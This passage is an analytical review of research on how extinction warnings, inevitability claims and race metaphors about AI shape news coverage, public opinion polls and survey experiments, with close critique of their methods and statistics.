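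*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, concludes that the experiments do not settle what happens to funding, expertise and regulatory attention. The evidence from governments is mixed. At the Bletchley summit, three of the four roundtables on risks were on subjects related to catastrophe, and only one was on subjects such as democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organisers said that existing international bodies and national governments could deal better with the other harms. But President Biden's executive order, issued the same week, covered bias, fraud, privacy and jobs as well as dangerous models. The Ford Foundation, a major funder of work on present harms, gave new grants of more than $1 million each to DAIR and the Algorithmic Justice League in August 2023, a few months after public interest in extinction peaked.

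If talk of extinction had been crowding out present harms, officials should have paid more attention to those harms once the talk faded in 2025. The Paris statement did stress inclusion and sustainability, but the American and British governments refused to sign it. When Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute, the government said that the institute would not focus on bias. The Trump administration was hostile to rules on both present harms and extinction risk. In those two countries, growth and security drew more attention away from present harms than talk of extinction had.

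### Whether extinction warnings mobilise people

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025 to find which messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. The researchers wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each respondent answered 15 questions, each showing four randomly chosen messages, and picked the most and the least compelling of the four. Respondents saw each message about three times on average.

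Jobs scored highest, followed by children. Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, and existential risk came last. Trippenbach and colleagues write in their summary that it was the weakest theme "across all demographics", but it came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and cannot connect an AI takeover with their own lives, but they did not test these explanations. The moderate score for weapons is a reason to doubt that people simply avoid thinking about mass death.

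The researchers work for organisations that campaign or advise on such issues, and they share the worry about extinction. They would presumably have liked the most direct message to work, which makes the result more credible. But this method always ranks some theme last, even if all six would persuade people to act, and nobody in the study had to sign or write anything. The top-ranked theme may not mobilise people either. In focus groups, people who cared deeply about jobs rarely saw them as a political matter and thought it was up to them to retrain.

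Trippenbach and colleagues also found that Google searches for "AI extinction" peaked when CAIS released its statement, but even then were very low, and that the Bletchley summit had little effect on them. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when newspapers reported the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had confided in a chatbot. That news seems to have raised public interest in regulation more than the previous two years of warnings about human extinction had.

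A warning about extinction can fail to mobilise people without distracting them from other harms. Suppose a woman rates the danger of job losses at 8 out of 10 and the danger of extinction at 4. After reading several headlines about extinction, she raises that rating to 5 but still rates job losses at 8, so the headlines have not distracted her from job losses. If a campaigner then asks which message would make her sign a petition, she will probably choose the one about jobs. Hoes and Gilardi measured how a message changed people's ratings, while Trippenbach and colleagues measured which message people preferred. Both found the public more concerned about immediate harms.

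This makes it unlikely that extinction warnings have distracted the general public from present harms. If they distracted anyone, it was more likely officials, journalists and donors, who heard them far more often. Campaigners can still benefit greatly from the support of a minority. In 2025 FLI published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. More than 134,000 people have signed it, over four times as many as signed the 2023 letter.

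## What news coverage says about AI and what the public expects

Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 American adults, found that their top sources of information about AI were social media, traditional news media and science communicators. Most voters who hear claims about AI's future therefore hear them through journalists and online posts, rather than by reading open letters or Senate transcripts.

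### How newspapers present AI's future

João Magalhães of the University of Manchester and Rik Smit of the University of Groningen studied how *The New York Times*, *De Volkskrant* in the Netherlands and *Folha de S.Paulo* in Brazil covered AI between June 2020 and September 2023. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* reports that they found the coverage more ambivalent than the hype critics often accuse journalists of. It presented AI's impact as unavoidable but its course as unknown, which the two researchers call "open-ended technological inevitability". This resembles the claim that AI's arrival is inevitable, without the claim that its course is fixed.

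Magalhães and Smit propose the term "mediated technological drama" as an alternative to hype. In this drama, governments, companies, experts and citizens struggle for power, and journalists take part as well as narrate. The term is useful because it covers alarm as well as enthusiasm. Comparisons of AI to nuclear weapons or climate impacts were common in all three newspapers. An article about a scientist who fears AI can leave readers as sure that powerful AI is coming as an enthusiastic article can.

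Magalhães thinks journalists who presented AI as inevitable "ended up serving the interests of Big Tech" and should have given more space to people who call for radical resistance. His criticism is fair where a newspaper went from saying that AI will affect people to saying that nobody can decide how. But he concedes that technology companies can push AI into people's lives in ways that are hard to avoid, so reporters who called some impact unavoidable were probably right. A theme can also recur in three newspapers without appearing in most of their articles.

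In *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) analyzed 208 articles published between July 2021 and June 2022 that had AI as a central topic: 60 from *The New York Times*, 48 from *The Washington Post* and 100 from *The Wall Street Journal*. Three graduate students coded the articles on 40 variables, including whether an article mentioned benefits or costs, whether it used superlatives or other grandiose language, and whom it quoted. The researchers checked the coders' agreement on part of the sample. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was generally high (above 0.8).

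The coverage was mostly cautious, and dealt more with everyday uses and present effects than with speculation about the future. Articles were more positive when the only people discussing an AI tool were its developers or vendors. The quotations may not have caused the tone, since a reporter writing a positive piece about a new product would naturally quote its makers. The sample also comes from a quiet period. AI coverage in these newspapers declined after peaking in 2019, and surged only in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT.

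Nielsen (2024), who directed the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at Oxford, drew on research to give a more critical account of AI coverage. He wrote that industry sources tend to lead the coverage and that reporters often take claims about AI's current or potential abilities at face value. He was describing news media as a whole, so he could be right even if three elite newspapers were careful in one year.

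Whether an article is positive or negative about AI is separate from whether it presents AI as inevitable. A gloomy article about job losses may treat the losses as certain, while an upbeat one about a hospital buying a diagnostic tool may make clear that the hospital could have refused. Counts of positive and negative articles are therefore poor evidence of how much newspapers spread the claim that AI is inevitable.

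### How AI professionals talk about speed

In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) used a much larger collection of texts, with 371,312 English-language newspaper articles from January 2018 to June 2024 and 1,391,195 tweets that verified accounts posted between January 2018 and April 2023. They sorted the vocabulary with a topic model, which represents each word as a list of numbers, so that words used in similar contexts have similar numbers, and then groups related words. The researchers named the groups themselves, choosing "Existential Risk" for one from Twitter that includes "singularity", "destroy" and "wipe out".

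They also conducted 57 interviews with people who work in AI, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023. Thirteen people took part both times. In the texts and interviews, the researchers identified three debates: whether developers should build AI from expert rules or let it learn from huge amounts of data, whether AI is a tool or more like a coworker, and whether to slow down or speed up its development.

Interviewees who wanted caution mentioned racial bias, environmental damage and the power of large companies. Many others favoured unrestricted development, and some of them considered the moral questions settled or outside their job. Most people who discussed moral issues emphasised either benefits or risks, but not both. Some rejected the idea of a trade-off. One interviewee argued that ethics and profit did not conflict, because customers would not use a model they distrusted.

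Many interviewees thought developers would inevitably keep scaling up their models. One predicted in 2021 that people would probably "keep pushing for the scale, whether that's good or bad", and added that it was not for him to judge. Interviewees also consistently assigned responsibility for difficult trade-offs to other people and institutions, even though they worked in AI and had more influence over it than most people.

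Anthis and his colleagues found their interviewees through LinkedIn events, and one researcher coded all the interviews, so the sample can't show how common such views are in the industry. The topic model can't show this either because, like a simple word count, it doesn't distinguish writers who assert a claim from those who deny it. A topic labelled "China Rising" contains the word "slowdown", which may well refer to China's economy. The published topics include "Acceleration" and "Transformation" but not inevitability, so the researchers' evidence on inevitability comes from the interviews.

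The researchers describe one way that framings could change AI development, though they do not claim to have measured whether this happens. A campaigner says that superintelligence is coming and that governments must therefore regulate it strictly, but investors remember only the first part and hurry to fund it. As an example, the researchers report that Sam Altman credited Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known advocates of slowing AI down, with a critical role in the decision to start OpenAI. In a 2015 email to Elon Musk, Altman gave a different reason, that someone other than Google should build AI first, so Yudkowsky's influence was at most part of the explanation.

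### Races, journeys, wars and buildings

The metaphors people use for AI can also affect how open to change its future sounds. Stone (2024), in *International AI Narratives Research*, examined a sample of more than 300,000 words from the EU, Britain and the United States. Much of it came from committee meetings, and he used social media comments on the same proceedings to represent the public. He sorted the metaphors into 22 framings, four of which dominated.

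| Framing | Who often used it | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Journey-race | Technology companies | The race has started, the prize is worth winning, and rules keep it fair |
| Journey | Civil servants | Everyone is making progress towards an unspecified place |
| War | Campaigners, academics, legislators, the public | An enemy threatens something precious |
| Building | Political leaders | People plan the result together and need good foundations |

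People who talk about a race already under way rarely ask whether to hold it, so the race metaphor best fits the claim that AI is inevitable. The building metaphor fits it worst, since people don't generally assume that a building has to go up.

Stone argues that campaigners accidentally help the industry by talking about AI as a war without agreeing on who the enemy is. In his account, the public doesn't think technology executives are evil enough to be the enemy, so it chooses a foreign state such as China and then wants American companies to win. This is a plausible account of how a warning could strengthen the race narrative, but Stone did not test it. He reports which framings each group preferred but not how often they used them, and people who comment on committee hearings are an unusual sample of the public. He also promotes his method to people who work on AI policy, who are more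 likely to want it if they believe their current wording is harming them.

He infers from the companies' consistent use of the race metaphor that they chose it deliberately. They may have, but people whose companies compete every day might talk that way without a strategy. The metaphor can support regulation. In his own example, Dario Amodei told senators that companies were racing to be first, and used this to argue for testing and auditing at regular checkpoints.

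### What Americans want and what they expect

Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) presents the results of a survey that Bryson Gillette conducted between 29 September and 5 October 2025 as a mandate for caution. The institute campaigns for a pause and for a ban on superintelligence, so it is not a neutral publisher.

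The survey defined superhuman AI as systems that significantly exceed the best human performance in virtually all cognitive tasks. Thirty percent of respondents said it should never be developed, and another 34 percent wanted developers to wait until they could show that it was safe and controllable. Only 16 percent supported development under current conditions, including 5 percent who wanted it as quickly as possible. Yet 67 percent expected somebody to build it, while 23 percent expected something to prevent it and 11 percent were not sure.

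These totals suggest that many people expect something they oppose, but they don't show how many. The 30 percent who wanted nobody ever to build superhuman AI could all be outside the 67 percent who expected it. But 64 percent wanted it either never or only once it was safe. Since 64 and 67 add up to 131, at least 31 percent of adults must have held that view and also expected superhuman AI. Some of them may have seen no conflict, because they expected developers to prove it safe before building it.

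The survey also tested how much people knew about what AI can already do. Those who knew more were more likely to expect superhuman AI and to object to building it without proof of safety.

| Score on AI's abilities | Expect superhuman AI | Want it never, or only once safe | Smallest possible overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 77% | 72% | 49% |
| Moderate | 66% | 64% | 30% |
| Low | 54% | 49% | 3% |

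Answers about speed are better evidence that people expect something different from what they want. About half of respondents expected developers to build expert-level AI, which would match skilled human experts at a wide range of tasks, "quickly with minimal safeguards". Only 17 percent supported developing it under current conditions. Even if all of those supporters also expected minimal safeguards, about a third of adults expected this kind of development without supporting it.

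The survey's wording may have raised these expectations. It described superhuman AI as something that companies including Meta and OpenAI intended to build, and that many researchers thought could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks. The question also measured what respondents expected to happen, not what they thought was possible. Those who expected superhuman AI to be prevented may have been thinking of technical obstacles or of government action. Those who expected it to be built may have thought that governments could stop it but wouldn't try. The result therefore shows that most Americans expect superhuman AI to be built, but it doesn't show how many think people are unable to prevent it.

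Before ChatGPT was released, Americans already put the likelihood of high-level machine intelligence within ten years at 54 percent, according to a survey by Zhang (2019) for the Center for the Governance of AI. They had mixed feelings about developing it and expected it to do more harm than good.

### How the question changes the answer about speed

*Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compared five national polls from 2026, by *The Economist* with YouGov, the Associated Press with the research organisation NORC, Quinnipiac University, CBS News with YouGov, and Fox News. The share of respondents who thought AI was moving too fast, or wanted companies to slow down or stop, ranged from 55 to 77 percent.

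| Poll | Sample | Question | Too fast, slow or stop | Current pace | Faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, 24–27 September | 1,202 adults | Should companies stop or slow powerful AI "until their safety can be evaluated", keep the current pace, or move faster? | 77% | 14% | 5% |
| Economist/YouGov, 2–5 October | 1,381 registered voters | Is AI "advancing too quickly or too slowly"? | 71% | 21% | 1% |
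| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | 2,140 adults | Is AI technology in the US developing too fast, not fast enough, or about right? | 64% | 27% | 8% |
| Fox News, 23–26 January | 1,005 registered voters | Is the use of AI in the US moving too quickly, too slowly, or at about the right pace? | 59% | 33% | 6% |
| CBS News/YouGov, 16–18 September | 2,051 adults | What should US companies do about the speed of AI research and development? | 55% | 37% | 7% |

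The largest difference is between two polls that asked nearly the same thing eight days apart. Quinnipiac's figure was 22 points higher than CBS News's, while sampling error would rarely produce a gap of more than about 4 points. Thirty percent chose to stop in Quinnipiac's poll, compared with 12 percent in CBS News's. Quinnipiac's question gave safety as a reason to stop or slow down and implied that the delay would end once someone had evaluated the systems, while the CBS News question did neither. Wording probably explains much of the gap, though AI incidents were also in the news that month and the two pollsters may have reached different kinds of people.

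The question in the *Economist* poll mentioned only "too quickly" and "too slowly", although 21 percent said the pace was about right. AP-NORC included the middle option in its question, and its figure for "too fast" was 7 points lower. The two polls also sampled different populations, so wording may not explain the whole difference.

After the 2023 pause letter, two organisations worded similar poll questions differently and found different levels of support. YouGov asked Americans in three different ways whether they would support a pause on some kinds of AI development, and 58 to 61 percent said yes. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, tried to put less pressure on respondents. It told them that "some" technology leaders had signed the letter, whereas one YouGov version said more than 1,000 had, and it briefly described other leaders' objections. It estimated that 51 percent of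 adults supported a pause and 25 percent opposed it. The objections alone may not explain the lower figure, since 60 percent supported a pause in a YouGov version that also included a statement of opposition.

Benton Institute's *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches* (2023) reports that 72 percent of voters wanted to slow AI down. YouGov ran the poll for the AI Policy Institute, which was set up partly to advocate for AI rules, and advocacy groups have good reason to choose the question that helps them most. But CBS News and Fox News, which do not campaign for a pause, also found majorities for "too fast" or "slow down". The exact percentage depends on the question, but there seems to be a majority whichever question is asked.

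People can also agree with policies that contradict each other. In the Bryson Gillette survey, where respondents rated each approach separately, 73 percent of adults supported "slow, heavily regulated" development and 64 percent supported an immediate pause, so some must have supported both. Among people who knew least about AI, heavy regulation was the most popular approach, but 39 percent also supported unrestricted development.

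### Leading China and keeping AI under control

Politicians who reject a slowdown usually cite China. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), based on a June survey of 3,488 adults, found that 43 percent considered it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in developing AI. Among Republicans and people who lean Republican, 54 percent held that view, compared with 34 percent of Democrats. It was also more common among people aged 65 and over (56 percent) than among those under 30 (26 percent). Of all adults surveyed, another 34 percent called US leadership somewhat important, and 22 percent said it was not too important or not at all important.

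In the AP-NORC poll, about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. About half gave that rating to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer gave it to competing with China, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). This is some evidence against Stone's fear that the public has adopted the industry's view of the race, at least as a top priority.

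Both pollsters let people rate a goal without giving up another, so someone who wants both human control and victory over China doesn't have to say which matters more. In the Bryson Gillette survey, 60 percent of respondents thought competition with other countries was a good reason to develop expert-level AI, and 73 percent supported slow, heavily regulated development, so at least 33 percent must have agreed with both. To learn what people would do if the two conflicted, pollsters would have to make them choose between stricter rules and a lead over China.

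Some people reject the conflict itself. Stephanie Stewart, a Utah science teacher who took part in the AP-NORC poll, said she didn't understand why Americans couldn't be "more humane about it than just to say, 'Well, they're doing it'".

### Whether expecting AI makes people passive

In the Bryson Gillette survey, the people who knew most about AI's abilities were the most likely to expect superhuman AI, and those who knew more were also more likely to support stronger regulation. This suggests that expecting advanced AI doesn't make people less interested in regulating it, as it would if the inevitability claim discouraged them. But this comparison is between groups, so within each group, the people who expected superhuman AI may still have been less supportive of regulation. Knowledge may also have led people both to expect superhuman AI and to want regulation, which could hide a discouraging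 effect of expecting it.

People also give up nothing by telling a pollster they support regulation. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota who expects self-driving trucks to take jobs like his, told reporters, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it," and added that AI was going to evolve. His first remark is about himself and is close to the truth, because one truck driver can't redirect an industry. It becomes resignation only if he also thinks that drivers, voters and legislators together could achieve nothing. Polls that ask whether AI will be built don't distinguish between these two beliefs.

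People's doubts may also be more about politicians than about AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 67 percent of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, and few thought either party had an advantage on the issue. A voter who wants strict rules but trusts neither party to write them has little reason to base her vote on AI, even if she thinks rules would work. Others, including many of the people worried about jobs in Trippenbach and colleagues' focus groups, don't see the problem as political at all.

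In autumn 2026 protesters gathered outside an OpenAI conference in San Francisco, and a small group demonstrated before a New York City Council hearing on AI safety. Data centres are more prominent in politics, and Fortune reports that they had become an issue in major races before the midterm elections. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously rejected a large data centre project after residents objected to how much water and electricity it would use.

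Opposition of this kind shows that people think they can influence what gets built near them, but it is weaker evidence of what they believe about AI. A resident worried about her electricity bill might object just as much to an aluminium smelter, and she may expect the company to build its data centre elsewhere. The developer in Tucson continued to pursue the project outside the city's jurisdiction. If enough towns refused, the delays could slow AI development and so weaken the claim that its course is fixed, even if the residents had no opinion about that claim.

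People's beliefs about what others think may affect their willingness to act as much as their own opinions do. Suppose 70 percent of a town's residents want slower AI development, but each of them thinks only 30 percent do. Many won't start a petition because they think it would fail, and the absence of petitions will then seem to confirm that few people object. Psychologists call this misperception pluralistic ignorance. It could make the futility claim self-fulfilling without changing anyone's opinion of AI. None of the five questions about speed asked people to estimate how many others agreed with them, and the Bryson Gillette report includes no such estimate, so these surveys don't show whether Americans know they are in the majority.

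### Where the beliefs come from

Expectations about AI can also come from sources other than industry messages and news reports, such as personal experience and films. In the Bryson Gillette survey, 46 percent of adults used AI tools at least once a week, and people who have watched chatbots improve for three years have their own reasons to expect further improvement. Among films, Theusch mentioned *The Terminator* (1984). A poll taken at one time can't separate these influences.

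Comparing people who use different news sources doesn't show whether coverage shapes their expectations, because people choose their sources. In the survey, the respondents who knew most about AI's abilities relied on science communicators and traditional news, while those who knew least relied on social media and traditional news. Reading about science may have led the first group to expect superhuman AI, or people who already took AI seriously may have sought it out. The survey's two measures of knowledge also gave opposite results. Only 15 percent of people with high test scores expected superhuman AI to be prevented, compared with 36 percent of those who called their own knowledge advanced or expert.

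Survey answers by party show some limits to politicians' influence on public opinion. Trump said in May 2026 that the United States was leading China in AI. In Pew's survey a month later, only 12 percent of Americans agreed, and 36 percent thought China was ahead. Even among Republicans, 30 percent thought China was ahead, while 17 percent thought the United States was.

Democrats may have responded more to the political argument. In the Fox News poll in January, 64 percent of Democrats thought the use of AI was moving too quickly, 10 points more than Republicans. By early October, after Trump had rejected calls for a slowdown and Democratic candidates had begun to attack him for it, 82 percent of Democrats in the *Economist* poll said that AI was advancing too quickly, 23 points more than Republicans. This is consistent with Democratic voters following their party, but they could have been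 reacting to the summer's AI incidents, and the two polls asked different questions. To separate these explanations, pollsters would have had to ask the same people the same question before and after the politicians took sides, and record which speeches and news reports they had seen.

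## Experiments that test what framings change

Survey experiments can measure the effect of a single message, which polls can't, and several teams have run them with messages about AI. Their results suggest that a short text can change people's beliefs about AI considerably, their views on rules for AI less, and their willingness to act hardly at all.

### One experiment from start to finish

In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) tested how political messages about AI and automation affect voters. They surveyed 11,418 adults in the United States, Germany and Italy between 10 October and 4 November 2024, just before the American presidential election. They registered their plan in advance, but published the results as a discussion paper, without peer review.

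The software randomly assigned people to one of four groups as they entered the survey. A control group of 3,304 read no message, 2,773 read an optimistic one, 2,691 a balanced one and 2,650 a pessimistic one. Random assignment should have made the groups alike on average in age, politics, earlier opinions and even traits that nobody measured.

Each message was a three-paragraph statement by a fictitious politician. The optimist predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised to keep the country at the cutting edge. The pessimist predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions, and promised to protect workers. The balanced politician called the future uncertain, mentioned both sets of effects and promised both kinds of policy. Participants had to answer questions about the statement correctly before continuing, so they knew it far better than most voters know a speech.

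The researchers then asked, "Should politicians intervene on automation/AI?" In the control group, 64 percent said yes. That share was 6.7 percentage points higher among people who had read the pessimistic statement, 4.0 points higher among those who had read the balanced one and 2.6 points lower among those who had read the optimistic one. The researchers adjusted these figures for characteristics such as age, occupation and country, which makes the estimates more precise.

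Some difference between the groups would have appeared by luck even if nobody had read anything. The standard error measures how much a difference would typically vary from one sample to another. For shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ in groups of *n*₁ and *n*₂ people, it is roughly

√( *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂ )

The 6.7-point difference between 64 percent of 3,304 people and 70.7 percent of 2,650 has a standard error of about 1.2 points, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 4.3 to 9.1 points. The pessimistic statement almost certainly had some effect.

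The same calculation for the optimistic statement gives a fall of between 0.1 and 5.1 points, which only just excludes zero. Battiston and colleagues write that their results also hold in simpler tests without the adjustment, but their appendix gives a P value of 0.095 for the optimistic statement, above the usual threshold of 0.05. So the optimistic statement may not have reduced demand for intervention.

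The averages also combine results from three countries where people reacted differently. The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of people who wanted politicians to intervene, with standard errors in brackets.

| Statement | United States | Germany | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −5.7 (2.1) | −2.4 (2.2) | +0.4 (2.0) |
| Balanced | +2.8 (2.1) | +0.3 (2.2) | +8.5 (2.0) |
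| Pessimistic | +6.3 (2.1) | +2.7 (2.3) | +10.8 (2.0) |

The results for this question are hard to reconcile with Battiston and colleagues' description of their findings as similar in all three countries. The pessimistic statement's effect was 8.1 points larger in Italy than in Germany, and the standard error of that difference is only about 3 points. In the German sample, none of the three statements had an effect distinguishable from zero.

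Random assignment also works less well if people drop out. About a third of those who began the survey did not finish it, and some quit at the questions about the statement. Younger, poorer and less educated people were more likely to quit at those questions, so the groups that read a statement no longer quite matched the control group. The researchers gave more weight to the kinds of people who were missing and got slightly stronger results. Weighting can correct for differences in age or income, but not for traits the researchers never recorded, such as patience.

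### From an opinion to a petition

After asking about policy, the researchers offered participants three real Change.org petitions, one for each statement. In the control group, 45 percent said they were willing to sign one. The share was 3.0 points lower among people who had read the optimistic statement and 3.5 points lower among those who had read the balanced one. The pessimistic statement made no clear difference.

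The researchers conclude that politicising AI reduces political engagement, but they found this for only two of their three statements, and only in what people said they would do. Almost 43 percent of all participants said they intended to sign, but only around 3 percent did. The researchers couldn't match the signatures to the statements people had read, so nobody knows whether the statements changed how many people actually signed.

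One result fits the idea that people hold back when they think others disagree with them. In a later survey, participants, even those who had chosen the optimistic petition, expected it to attract far fewer signatures than the other two. The researchers think this probably explains why the optimistic statement did not make optimists more likely to sign.

People over 65 were an exception to the general lack of enthusiasm, as the pessimistic statement raised their willingness to sign a petition by 6.7 points. The researchers examined many subgroups, and some will look unusual by chance, so the result would need replication before a campaign relied on it.

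Support for political intervention also differed from support for particular laws. The pessimistic statement raised the share of people who mentioned job losses by 12.1 points, but it increased support for redistribution, such as higher minimum wages or unemployment benefits, by about as much as the optimistic statement did. Support for a robot tax depended more on the message and was clearly higher after the pessimistic statement than after the optimistic one. People who accept that AI threatens jobs may still not know which law would help.

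### Messages about energy, elections and work

In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) compared beliefs and policy views more directly. They gave each of 2,142 Americans one of four short texts or none. Two texts described how AI can save energy, particularly in buildings, and two described how much electricity AI consumes. One text of each kind came from a scientist and the other from a journalist. Participants answered on scales from −100 to 100, and the table shows how far the texts moved the average answer.

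| Question | Positive texts | Negative texts |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI affect the environment for better or worse? | +20.5 | −29.4 |
| Support for stricter environmental rules on AI companies | −4.2 | +5.4 |
| Support for subsidies for AI-enabled heating and cooling | +15.4 | −6.3 |
| Plans to use AI in future | −0.6 | −9.3 |

The texts changed beliefs about the environment roughly five times as much as they changed support for regulation. The effects on regulation are also uncertain. Because the researchers had predicted the direction of each effect, they used one-sided tests, which check for a change only in that direction and so give half the usual P value. The P values were 0.027 for the negative texts and 0.069 for the positive ones. Two-sided tests would give about 0.05 and 0.14. Brodeur and colleagues list lower support for regulation among the effects of the positive texts in their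 abstract, although they acknowledge in the results that this effect missed the 5 percent level.

The effect on subsidies was probably large because, as the researchers suggest, the positive texts and the subsidy were both about saving energy in buildings. A message seems to influence policy views most when the policy is an obvious response to it. Someone who hears only that China is ahead in AI has much less basis for an opinion when a pollster asks about a licensing law.

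It made little difference whether a scientist or a journalist supplied the information. But neither sells AI, so the source of a claim may still matter. To test whether people discount an executive's forecast, a study would have to attribute the same words to an executive and to someone with nothing to gain.

People also draw conclusions about AI in general from one use of it. The texts about electricity lowered expectations of AI's effect on humanity by 10.5 points. *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) reports a similar reaction, in which information about political campaigns' deceptive uses of AI raised support for a complete stop to AI development and use. Even in the control group, 39 percent of Republicans and 28 percent of Democrats favoured a ban.

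In the election study, people who learned about the deception also became more likely to favour safety over innovation in regulation, although what they had learned concerned harm and not how much safety rules slow innovation. So people can change which side of a trade-off they favour without doubting that the trade-off exists. A company that convinced everybody that safety rules slow innovation might still fail to convince them to oppose the rules.

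Experiments on automation have produced less consistent results. *Automation and Public Policy Preferences* (Ladreit, 2022) gave Americans a story about automation and found no increase in support for government intervention. Two years later, the pessimistic politician's statement raised that support in the United States. This may be because the politician had promised to protect workers, so participants had just read that intervention was the answer. Entman's definition of framing separates a problem from its remedy, but an experiment can separate their effects only if some participants read about the problem alone.

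An average can also hide reactions that cancel out. Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) gave people in the United States and Germany scientific information about the likely effects of automation on work. The information reduced their worries, but it raised or lowered their demand for policy depending on their prior beliefs. If half of a sample becomes 8 points more favourable to a policy and the other half 8 points less, the average effect is zero even though the message changed many people's minds.

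In 2018, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe tested the race narrative with an experiment on an American–Chinese arms race, part of their survey for the Center for the Governance of AI. Their messages mostly had little effect. But the experiment was specifically about an arms race, and it predates the current contest over chatbots and chips.

### What FrameWorks tested

Of the 8,255 people in the FrameWorks Institute's research, 7,867 took part in survey experiments. Another 250 answered a pilot survey, 100 gave short interviews and 36 joined focus groups. But much of the advice in FrameWorks' guide for advocates relies on these smaller groups. The four mindsets come from earlier interviews, which can show how people reason but not how many reason that way.

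In its experiments, FrameWorks compared people who read one of 32 short messages with people who read nothing. Those given a message had to keep it on the screen for at least 30 seconds. Participants then answered questions about bias in AI, whether AI needs humans, and policies such as independent audits of training data.

Two messages that described the people who select data, design systems and interpret results reduced agreement with the idea that AI doesn't need humans by about 4 and 6 percent. A message that AI "echoes" the interests of the powerful increased agreement that biased generative AI causes harm by 6.5 percent, while a version that mentioned only society's biases had a much smaller effect. FrameWorks scored the answers from 0 to 100 and labels these results as percentage changes from the control group. If they are relative changes, a 6 percent reduction from a score of 50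 is only 3 points.

The number of messages tested is another reason for caution. If 32 messages had no effect and each was tested on five outcomes, about 8 of the 160 comparisons would still appear statistically significant by chance at the usual 0.05 threshold. FrameWorks' supplement gives numerical effects for seven messages, so readers can't see how the others did or how many comparisons FrameWorks made.

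The guide's claims rest on different kinds of evidence:

| Claim | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| Describing the people behind AI weakens the belief that it needs no humans | Survey experiment and interviews |
| Comparing AI to an amplifier weakens the belief that it is unbiased | Survey experiment |
| Defining AI as a process that finds patterns in data corrects misconceptions | Pilot survey and focus groups |
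| Adding that AI isn't conscious calms fears of a takeover | Focus groups and interviews |
| Presenting AI as an issue of social power makes people think of regulation | Interviews |

Unlike the experiments, the pilot survey had no control group. Everyone answered nine questions, read one of five definitions of AI, and answered the same questions again. Their understanding improved, and FrameWorks concluded that reading a definition was enough to improve it. But some people may have improved because they thought harder the second time.

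FrameWorks ran an experiment that could have given the claim about social power better support. It tested two messages about a system "rigged" by the wealthy or by corporations, but the supplement reports no effects for them. The guide instead describes interviews in which people who read about powerful companies suggested more transparency and better regulation of the industry. These people had just read a call for accountability when a researcher asked them about solutions, so they may have been repeating what they had read.

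### The claim that talk of inevitability discourages people

FrameWorks advertises its guide as a way to move from talk of "inevitable harms" to talk of how people can design AI differently. Its chief executive, Kendall-Taylor, argues that people think of AI as either utopian progress or an unavoidable apocalypse, and that both ideas "suffer from the curse of inevitability". In this account, people who believe nobody can stop AI see no reason to try, so the prediction comes true.

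This is the self-fulfilling version of the futility claim. It is plausible, but Kendall-Taylor cites no experiment for it, and FrameWorks' published research doesn't contain one. None of the 32 messages asserts or denies that AI is inevitable. The messages about the people behind AI come closest to denying it, but someone can know that engineers build AI and still think that nothing will stop them.

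Participants in FrameWorks' experiments rated whether it was realistic to believe that the government, companies or society could reduce bias in AI. If a message about inevitability discourages people, these ratings should fall. But FrameWorks didn't test such a message, and its supplement doesn't report how any message affected these ratings or support for policies.

No published experiment appears to vary the inevitability wording alone. The nearest is an older one, *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, which compared a framing of AI as social progress with a framing of AI as Pandora's box. People who read the progress framing were more supportive of AI. But Pandora's box suggests that AI is dangerous as well as impossible to take back, so the difference can't be attributed to inevitability. It is also unclear whether the progress framing raised support or the Pandora's box framing lowered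 it, because the two were compared only with each other.

A better test would give participants articles about advanced AI that differ in only one sentence. One version would say that companies will build it whatever governments decide, and another that governments can still decide whether and when companies build it. A third could say that advanced AI will arrive but that its timing and design are open, which would separate the effect of saying it will arrive from the effect of saying its course is fixed. Researchers would ask participants whether they think regulation could work, whether they support a particular law, and whether they would sign a petition for it.

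It is hard to predict how people would react to being told that AI is inevitable. They might give up, or they might decide that the country needs rules sooner, as several senators did in 2023. Readers became more likely to want intervention after the pessimistic politician predicted that AI would cause job losses, but he also proposed a remedy. Perhaps inevitability discourages people only when nobody suggests one.

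Such an experiment would have to be large. If 64 percent of people support a law, researchers need about 4,000 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a change of 3 points. With 1,000 in each group, they could reliably detect only changes of about 6 points or more. A small study that found no effect would therefore be poor evidence that the wording is harmless.

### Effective messages that mislead

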